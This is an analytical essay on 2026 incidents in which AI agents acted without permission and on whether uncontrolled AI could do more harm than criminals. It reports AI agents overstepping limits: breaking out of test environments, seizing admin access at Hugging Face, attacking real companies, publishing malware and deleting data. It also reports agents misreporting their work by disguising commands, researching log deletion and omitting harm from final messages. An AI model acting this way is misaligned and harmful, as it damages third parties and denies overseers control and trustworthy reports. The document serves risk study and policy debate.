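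OpenAI had received warnings for weeks. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet around 26 May, 55 days before the company connected its agents with Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the company resumed its hacking tests two days later. For most of this time OpenAI had the technical means to stop the agents, but the people who could have ordered it did not understand what was happening.

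### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In each, the task was to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

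The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the system as real at some point in each run but continued.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. The model took the company's credentials and used them to get into more of its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

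During an exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real and unrelated to the exercise.

A fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic explains that the original search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of runs with internet access. In one of these runs, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of a SecurityWeek article, reports that the model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information.

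These break-ins went unnoticed for far longer than the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic found the first three on 24 July, about three months after the earliest, and the fourth about seven months after it happened. The two companies it could reach in July had not noticed anything. Victims of extortion learn of an attack from the ransom demand, and victims of theft learn of it when the money is gone, but a company has no such signal when an agent takes a few hundred rows of data to finish an exercise.

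In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since the models had orders to attack and were wrong about where they were. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That judgement seems fair for the research model that stopped, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well because that model kept attacking after identifying the company as real. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that by September Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, whose behaviour the article calls reckless.

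The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence that AI agents tend to act without permission than Anthropic's cases are. Anthropic had told its models to break into something and had set no limits on where to look. OpenAI had also given its agents hacking tasks, but Hugging Face was not their target, and the agents had to escape a closed environment to reach it.

Other testers had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. In October, agents run by Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. The AI company Cohere said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

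### Government websites and the California lawsuit

OpenAI's internal review found that its agents had made contact with several governments. In September the company disclosed that the agents had used two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read only public information there and that OpenAI found no evidence of a compromise.

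Transluce, an independent research lab, found a more hostile case in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found agents misusing the sites of other federal agencies and five states, though it could not clearly trace all of this activity to OpenAI.

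The Australian government opened an investigation in September after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents got into government databases holding sensitive health information. That would be more serious than access to national statistics, which do little harm if leaked, because a leak of patients' records can't be undone.

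The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports his claim that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases. According to Inc. Russia's account of the complaint, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, some involving employees' personal data. The complaint also lists incidents at RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

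No court has tested these allegations. Bonta's office says that OpenAI admitted the figure of 80. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The figure is also a poor measure of damage, because nobody can estimate the total harm from a count if "losing control" covers both the attack on Hugging Face and an agent that reads a public web page it should have left alone.

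### Deleted data and wrong payments

The widest survey of harm in ordinary use is *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) from Texas A&M University. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked them against more detailed sources. They kept 199, removing, among others, those in which no decision by an agent had caused the harm. Only 72 of the 199 had caused harm in the real world. Most of the rest were attacks that researchers had staged on products to show that the attacks worked.

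No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 cases. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, while unwanted disclosure of data and breaches of containment accounted for 10 each. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of the company SaaStr, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Anthropic's Claude Code removed the systems that ran the website DataTalks.Club. The assistant OpenClaw was told only to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its memory of the conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

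In another case, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet transferred $441,000 after mishandling an amount in the wrong unit. The effect on the owner was much like that of a theft, although no thief was involved.

Many of these cases are accidents rather than, strictly, unsanctioned behaviour. Wang and colleagues attribute 23 of the 72 to a wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient, chosen by an agent that was trying to do its job. Agents clearly exceeded their task in 10 cases and broke an explicit instruction in 7. In another 21, the agent took a drastic step that nobody had forbidden but that a careful organisation would have made it confirm. Clear unsanctioned behaviour therefore makes up about a quarter of the cases, or about half if those 21 are included. AI models assigned these labels, and when the team had another model label the 72 cases afresh, it chose the same cause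 in only 55.

#### Rebuilding the incidents

News reports often blame a particular cause without testing it. Wang and colleagues tested 96 incidents by rebuilding them offline, some more than once, for a total of 108 replications. AI agents did most of the building, and ordinary code decided whether harm had occurred. Nearly every replication had two versions. One contained the hazard that the report blamed, and the other was the same except that the hazard was missing. The effect of the hazard is then

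effect = probability of harm with the hazard − probability of harm without it

In the Replit case, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the live database instead of the temporary one used in the control version. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs. In the Australian case, models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted part of a mock health portal in 14 of 15 runs, but in none of the 30 control runs.

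Across all replications, five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of runs without it. Wang and colleagues built every environment around a situation in which an agent had already failed, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The paper's headline figure is that 89% of replications reproduced the harm, but that counts runs with older or weaker models and with revised versions of replications that had failed. In the main experiment, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. The $441,000 transfer was not among those 57, and only a much weaker model repeated it.

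The agent's surroundings affected harm far more than the choice of model did. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. The team found at least one cause in 118 of the 208 harmful runs it examined. In 94 of those 118, the agent had been told to take the harmful step or had never seen the hazard. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a warning after each step about the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 run in 40. But in 42 of the 208 runs, an agent saw the hazard and went ahead anyway, and changing the task or the warnings helped little.

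The team could recreate only the beginning of the Hugging Face incident. It gave 70 agents separate workspaces, and half of them could not complete their tasks without a key that had been given to another agent. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for it there. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of them posted. In another version, the team forbade agents to message one another, and 39 of 50 sent messages anyway, though that version also included a sentence about scoring that was absent from the real incident. The agents ran on a small Anthropic model, so the first step of the July incident does not seem to require a model as unusually persistent as OpenAI's.

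It is harder to reproduce an agent breaking out of its environment. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce three other incidents from model evaluations, no model took the reported step, such as reaching a machine outside the test. They point out that a failed replication doesn't show a report to be false, because the report may omit what led the agent to take that step. Still, their experiments support the reports of deleted data much better than the reports of agents leaving their environment, which matter most to the claim about uncontrolled AI.

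### How the damage compares with cybercrime

The table sorts the incidents into the five categories and sets them beside the worst cases of conventional cybercrime.

| Harm | What agents have done | Known damage | Worst conventional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, fraud and intrusion | Broken into Hugging Face and targets of Anthropic's models; accessed Australian health portals | Credentials and private data taken; two weeks of repairs at Hugging Face, according to California; nearest financial loss a mistaken transfer of $441,000 | $1.5 billion (Bybit, state attack) |
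| Large-scale disruption | Deleted databases and other systems at single companies | Lost data and interrupted work, with no known spread to other companies | $10 billion (NotPetya, state attack) |
| Mass casualties | No confirmed case | None | 42 to 67 American patients over six years, from all ransomware attacks on hospitals |
| Deception and manipulation | Tried to get people to add malware to an open-source project; sent a false police tip; published an article attacking a software engineer | No measured financial loss | $7.2 billion in a year from cryptocurrency investment fraud |
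| Lasting loss of control | No confirmed case | None | None |

The $441,000 transfer is about four times the average loss in a data-breach complaint to the FBI. The theft from Bybit was about 3,400 times as large as that transfer. If all 72 real-world incidents in the Texas A&M collection had cost $441,000 each, the total would be about $32 million over 22 months, or 0.15% of the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 alone. Even $441,000 per incident is surely too high, because the collection includes incidents such as the deletion of 200 emails. If there were also a hundred unreported incidents for every reported one, and each cost as much, the total would be about $3.2 billion, which is still less than 1% of GovAI's estimate of what cybercrime costs the world in one year.

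A single attack by AI agents on the scale of NotPetya would overturn this comparison. The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level access at a company that many other developers rely on, and they could have used it to do much more harm. They didn't extort anyone or wipe anything important, apparently because neither would have helped them with the tests, but an agent with a different task might have had a reason to do either.

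Precautions could cost more than the damage. After the July incident, OpenAI cut off its research agents' access to several services and shut down the family of models responsible. In September it announced that it was pausing the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. The pause lasted five days, according to the California complaint. GovAI's estimate counts security spending as a cost of cybercrime, so a fair comparison should also count the cost of these precautions. OpenAI's technical report does not include a figure for that cost.

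The shutdown is also relevant to the last row of the table. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work involving the models by 23 July. It then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The delay shows that even a cooperative developer can lose track of models running on its own machines, but the agents themselves did not prevent the shutdown.

Nearly all of the harm to Hugging Face seems to be additional to what criminals would have caused anyway, because no person ordered the attack and criminals had no access to the research model behind most of it. Some benefits offset the damage, since Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, and OpenAI reported others to the maker of the compromised software. The wrong payments and deletions are additional too, because they were agents' mistakes and criminals would rarely have caused the same losses otherwise.

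### How far the record can be trusted

Most of the serious intrusions happened in tests with reduced safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often products do the same. OpenAI says its products' safeguards would have detected the July attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what its models did. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the companies with the most to lose if they are wrong. The tests still matter because the most capable unreleased models run in them, sometimes with fewer restrictions than released products have, and because an intrusion does the same damage whether the agent came from a test or a product.

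Developers also decide much of what the public learns. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to a period ending on 13 July, which excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR says the text discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR took no payment for the work but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

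Agents' logs are incomplete and sometimes misleading. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts, but they were so long that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another. METR saw such falsification only on a small scale, but it found that agents had researched how to alter or delete their records. In 77 of 136 harmful runs in the Texas A&M experiments, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm, so an owner who relies on such messages may never find out why the data disappeared.

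Other errors make the record look worse than it should. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 incident records, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. In two cases the original sources contradicted the story. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster's own investigation found that people had done it. The collection also probably contains too many dramatic failures, because reporters are more likely to cover those than uneventful sessions.

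Counts from different sources are also hard to compare. METR and OpenAI treat 700 attacking agents as part of one incident, and Anthropic counts four runs against the same company as one. California cites 80 losses of control at one developer, while Axios reported in September on tens of thousands of logged incidents, most of them not known to have caused harm. These figures could all be correct, because "incident" can mean anything from a blocked attempt to an agent spending a weekend inside a company's network.

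Reported incidents have become more frequent. The Texas A&M collection contains 13 suitable cases without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. But people also gave agents more work in 2026, and journalists paid more attention after July. Determining whether agents became more dangerous would require knowing how often people used them, and nobody has published that figure for the whole industry.

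Anthropic is a partial exception. Its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond the four incidents it had disclosed. That suggests such break-ins are very rare, but most of those transcripts may come from settings in which a break-in was impossible or pointless. The British institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six runs. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour, because both depend heavily on the task and on what the investigators count.

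Even a perfect record would be weak evidence about very rare disasters. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. None of Anthropic's 141,006 runs caused a catastrophe, so the upper limit is about one in 47,000 per run. Based on these data alone, a developer that made a million such runs a year could expect anywhere from zero to about 21 catastrophes. Real runs are also not independent, since 700 agents attacked together, and the next models will be more capable than the ones in the sample.

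## Why might an uncontrolled AI be worse than a criminal with the same AI?

AI agents acting without permission have so far done much less damage than criminals, so the claim that they could do more depends on an argument about how the two differ. The main objection is that a criminal with the same model can do on purpose whatever an uncontrolled AI can do, so misuse already covers the harm. For example, if a model can break into a hospital's network, a gang using it can choose the hospital, wait for the worst moment and keep the attack going until somebody pays.

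Recent attacks support the objection. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) argues that hackers have so far gained more from AI agents than anyone else. In July 2026, attackers with suspected links to China used agents built on open-source tools against Taiwan's government. Starting from one portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel files. The North Korean group Kimsuky runs models on its own machines, so no AI company can read the instructions it gives them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned of better-equipped swarms of agents that malicious people would deploy deliberately. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes him and agrees that purpose-built swarms would be far more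 dangerous.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same reasoning to defence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They treat AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, whose effects depend on how people adopt it over decades. Because a model cannot distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, they want the main defences against misuse to sit outside the model, in email filters, better-secured software and checks on dangerous purchases. These defences would also protect against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. A well-secured server, for example, keeps out stray AI agents as well as criminal gangs.

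But the objection shows only that a criminal *could* cause the same harm. Whether one *would* is a separate matter, as a rough formula makes clear:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average damage per success

An uncontrolled AI can add harm by attempting attacks that nobody would have ordered, or by doing damage that a person would have avoided. Some defences, such as the threat of prison, also work only on people. With the same model and the same target, an uncontrolled AI's chance of success is similar to that of a criminal using the AI, or lower, because the criminal can help when the agent gets stuck. Better security reduces the chance of success in both cases.

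Misuse and unsanctioned behaviour can also occur in the same attack. Unit 42, a security company's research team, observed a session in which a model failed to exploit a weakness, judged the target to be of little value and looked for a better one. According to Il Foglio, no human had asked it to change targets. A criminal who starts an attack may not control where it ends, so it could cause more harm than the criminal intended.

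### What an uncontrolled AI might have that criminals lack

Police can arrest a criminal but not an AI agent. *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, describes this as what was new about that summer's intrusions. But many people who profit from cybercrime, such as North Korea's state hackers, are already out of reach of their victims' police. The difference therefore matters less for most cybercrime than for extreme attacks, which even well-protected gangs and governments may avoid for fear of retaliation.

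Agents may still respond to the prospect of detection, but sometimes by doing something worse. In METR's interpretation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject dishonest answers. The law can also deter the company that runs an agent, if investigators can identify that company.

An uncontrolled agent doesn't need profit, as most criminals do, so it may attack a target with nothing worth stealing. Anthropic's model did this when it broke into a real company that had the same name as a fictional one. Such an agent also has no reason to leave the victim able to pay. But profit is also why criminals repeat the same fraud millions of times, which causes most of the losses from cybercrime. An agent that breaks in to finish a task has no reason to do it again once the task is over. Uncontrolled agents would therefore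 probably carry out fewer attacks than criminals, but with less to restrain the worst of them.

A stronger argument is that an uncontrolled AI may be an unreleased model that criminals do not have. Criminals had no access to the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Harm from such a model adds to the harm criminals cause, unless they would have done the same with an older model. But this advantage over criminals is temporary. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) observe in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that open models are not far behind those of the leading companies. If criminals get an equally capable model a year later, the developer's own agents can do things during that year that criminals cannot. Each new generation of models starts another such period, which ends early if someone steals the model.

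Those agents also work inside the developer's systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's account of the July takeover is milder. On 18 November the company disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote but never ran scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

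A criminal can get similar access by bribing an employee, but one employee cannot work in a thousand places at once, as an AI could. The developer also has advantages, since it can record what its agents do and inspect the model. These help only if someone reviews and understands the results, and at OpenAI the people who received the warnings did not understand them for weeks. Deliberate, lasting abuse of a trusted position by an AI is still hypothetical, as Sourbut says.

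AI agents' speed and coordination impressed investigators most in 2026, but these abilities add little to the argument that an uncontrolled AI might be worse than a criminal with the same AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts that Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report, had expected to find a few agents leaving each other notes but found large, organised teams. Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* adds that copies of an AI system could pool everything each of them learns, which people cannot do. But a criminal can also run many copies and get the same speed. Approving the main steps takes the criminal a little time, and the agents may benefit from a person's judgement about which targets matter.

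The last proposed difference is that many copies of one model may fail in the same way at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 companies each use an agent with a 1-in-100,000 chance per day of wiping its company's data. If the failures are independent, about one company loses its data each day, and specialists can help it recover. If all the agents share a single trigger, nothing happens for 274 years on average, and then all 100,000 companies lose their data on the same day. The average number of losses per day is the same in both cases, but the damage is probably much greater in the second because there aren't enough specialists, spare machines or unaffected suppliers to help every company.

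A gang seeking the same result would have to get into 100,000 companies, whereas the agents are already inside with permission. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they see the concentration of power in one supplier as the bigger problem. They compare reliance on one model to reliance on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when worms spread through computers that nearly all ran it. People wrote those worms, however, so an uncontrolled AI's advantage over criminals is limited here. A criminal who learns how to mislead one copy of an agent may be able to mislead all of them. In May 2026 an attacker got Bankr, an AI assistant that makes payments on command, to hand over about $175,000.

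### What criminals have that an AI may lack

AI agents keep to an aim less reliably than criminals do. A gang that wants money will still want it next month, and it will change its methods when a bank blocks one of them. Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, explains that a language model has no memory, so the program that runs an agent must describe the task and its history at every step. If the description leaves something out, the aim can change. The agent that wrote the email-copying scripts did so after its context, the text it works from, was reset. An agent that drifts like this can do damage, but it would have trouble keeping up a campaign against people trying to stop it.

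An uncontrolled agent might also have trouble spending stolen money. Criminals launder money through accomplices, false identities and front companies. An agent can hold and send cryptocurrency, but it would usually need people, or convincing impersonations of people, to turn a large stolen sum into property or cash. An agent buying only computing time might not need either if a seller accepted cryptocurrency and made few checks on its customers.

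A criminal can also collect a package, threaten a witness or walk into a building. Bengio answers that an AI without a body could manipulate people into acting for it. This is plausible for small errands, but each person it recruits might become suspicious.

Finally, criminals can buy new servers when police seize theirs, but an AI system stops when its last running copy stops, unless somebody starts it again. At present, nearly all the most capable models run on machines that belong to identifiable companies. Much of the argument about lasting harm depends on the technical question of how far an escaped system could overcome its reliance on such machines.

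### Rogue AI, accident or negligence?

Some critics reject the comparison with criminals because they think the word "rogue" misdescribes what happened. Techdirt calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines but obscures the important issues. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objects to a podcaster's story of "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. He cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also found the language misleading but agrees that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that testing and containment need to improve massively.

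Newport blames the way companies build agents, and says nobody fears that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, will go rogue. In an agent, a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out with real tools, reports the result to the model and repeats the process. The model produces steps that look plausible but that people might not accept. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog damages the neighbours' cars, its owner was foolish to attach a dangerous tool to an unpredictable animal. He calls running such an agent for days without supervision "spectacularly negligent".

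The charge of negligence is convincing, given how many warnings OpenAI received, but the explanation of the agents' behaviour is weaker. AlphaFold has no tools for attacking anyone, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how agents will behave. The agents did not behave like an unpredictable dog either, since hundreds of them joined the same attack. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent, and persistence may explain such behaviour better than a tendency to produce plausible text.

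The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary prefers the term "normal accident", from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that even flawless management cannot prevent occasional failures in very complex systems. The commentary compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The incident led to the first computer emergency response team, but an international system of such teams wasn't in place until about 2005.

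"Accident" and "negligence" are conflicting explanations, though critics often treat them as one. If the July attack was a normal accident in Perrow's sense, better management would not have prevented it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, conclude that known methods of control would have prevented it, so negligence seems the better description of that attack. They do not think that known methods will be enough for more capable agents.

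The reply to all these critics is that damage does not depend on intent. The Morris worm had no intentions, and its author did not mean to disable anything, but thousands of machines stopped working. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, identifies six ways AI causes harm, three of them unintentional. A reader commenting on Newport's essay made a similar point, noting that the AI in the well-known paperclip thought experiment also does exactly what its makers asked, yet turns the world into paperclips.

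The usual categories of AI harm are also hard to separate. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, starts from the common definitions, in which misuse means that people wanted the bad outcome and misalignment means that the AI wanted it. She then imagines Bob, who buys an AI to plan his business strategy although he suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. When these systems eventually devote all the universe's resources to thriving 21st-century businesses, the result is hard to classify as misuse, misalignment or accident. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse, and understands another participant to be saying that such disasters may account for most of the danger.

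On 16 October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", a category that doesn't require guessing at motives. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that break the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes a similar approach from safety engineering, which treats accidents in general as failures of control. On that view, an event can be both an accident and a loss of human control over an AI.

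The choice of words affects who is held responsible and what people expect next. Newport suspects that AI companies would rather have the public scared than angry. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, warns more generally that the companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. If carelessness is the main cause of the incidents, they should become rarer once companies adopt ordinary security precautions. If the cause is that agents increasingly pursue goals in ways nobody intended and learn to hide their reasoning, incidents should become more damaging even at careful companies. The events of 2026 don't show which prediction is right, because the companies involved had not taken those precautions.

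### A new kind of attacker

Bengio gives one of the fullest arguments that uncontrolled AI deserves its own category. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, and he says that no such system existed when he wrote. His argument has four steps:

1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine.
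2. A computer that could learn as well as people do would overtake them, because it can copy itself, share what the copies learn and read far faster.
3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a system of this kind that acts on its own.
4. If its goals did not reliably include human well-being, it could do enormous harm whenever people competed with it or got in its way.

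Bengio says the fastest way such a system could arise is for a genocidal person to build one deliberately. That is misuse, at least to begin with, so it supports the objection as much as the claim. Such a system could also arise without a malicious person, because an AI that must achieve a goal sets itself smaller goals along the way, and these may be harmful. Bengio imagines a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer systems that comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. He concedes that this process is less well understood than human malice, but it is the one that would produce additional harm.

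Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States call a powerful rogue AI a possible "novel class of threat actor". Defence planners prepare for hostile states and groups of people, but an AI system might have different motives, and threats might not work on it. As evidence, Generous and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived overseers, persuaded people better than humans did and showed some potential to copy themselves. These results come from separate tests and mostly concern capability. They do not show that one system would combine these abilities or use them against a country without being told to. The researchers also wrote in 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival.

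In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a dangerous system would fail at minor tasks long before anyone put it in a position to do serious harm, because organisations give a system more responsibility only as it proves reliable. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down, and nobody will put it in charge of anything important.

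The events of 2026 partly support this argument and partly weaken it. OpenAI did shut down the models responsible, but the agents had done their damage during testing, before anyone had given them an important job. Kapoor and Narayanan now admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

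They still treat the incidents as primarily a security problem and would rather address specific dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, than treat every uncontrolled agent as inherently catastrophic. They also find it reassuring that the misbehaviour became widely known while agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is some comfort, but investigators are most likely to catch the agents that are worst at hiding. One of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months even though the model made no known effort to conceal it.

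### How 272 experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks that AI might pose over the following five years. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

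Three of the risks are directly relevant to the comparison. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from abilities such as hacking, deception and self-copying, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "AI misalignment" is the closest to uncontrolled AI.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions |
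|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The experts therefore rated deliberate misuse as only somewhat more likely than misalignment to end in catastrophe. When they chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most for any risk, and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities.

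The half-point difference between 21.0% and 21.5% does not measure how much harm uncontrolled AI adds. The categories overlap, and the confidence intervals for the two figures run from about 15% to 27%. Experts also rated the probability only of risks within their own expertise, so the group of experts differs from risk to risk. Measuring the additional harm would also require an estimate of how much harm would remain if only people could use the AI, which the survey did not collect.

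The probabilities themselves are even less certain than their ranking. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although they defined catastrophe far more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's financial threshold for catastrophe may also be easy to reach. GovAI estimates that ordinary cybercrime already costs more than $100 billion a year, so an expert could count many small losses together as a catastrophe without imagining any single disaster.

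### Why the claim depends on rare, very large events

Invented numbers can illustrate what the claim requires. Suppose uncontrolled agents cause 10,000 incidents a year that cost $10,000 each, and there is also a 5% chance each year of one event that costs $500 billion, about fifty times the original estimate of NotPetya's damage.

ordinary incidents: 10,000 × $10,000 = $100 million a year

rare event: 5% × $500 billion = $25 billion a year

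More than 99% of the expected harm comes from the rare event. Even if ordinary incidents became a hundred times as common, they would cost $10 billion a year, or 2% of GovAI's estimate for cybercrime. The claim that agents could do worse harm than criminals therefore depends on the risk of rare, extreme events, unless agents come to cause far larger ordinary losses.

The $25 billion also includes harm that criminals with the same model might cause anyway. If criminals alone would create a 4% yearly chance of the same event, uncontrolled agents add one percentage point, or $5 billion a year in expected harm.

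The result changes in proportion to the assumed probability:

| Assumed yearly chance of the $500 billion event | Expected harm per year | Chance that ten years pass without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 billion | 60% |
| 0.5% | $2.5 billion | 95% |
| 0.05% | $250 million | 99.5% |
| 0.005% | $25 million | 99.95% |

At a yearly chance of one in 5,000, the rare event would add no more harm on average than the ordinary incidents. It is hard to tell from experience which row is right, because a decade without disaster is the most likely outcome in all of them.

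Insurers face a similar problem. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, begin with a standard insurance model in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from a random number of events:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of events up to time *t*, and each *Z* is the loss from one event. The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year times the average loss per event. In its simplest form, the model assumes that losses are independent, which fits separate deletions of data better than many copies of an AI failing together. It also requires analysts to know what kinds of events can happen. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list them all for advanced AI. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones.

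They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, in a wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour. Such detail helps insurers estimate the damage, since they know which buildings they cover, but it helps less with the probability, which remains a matter of judgement.

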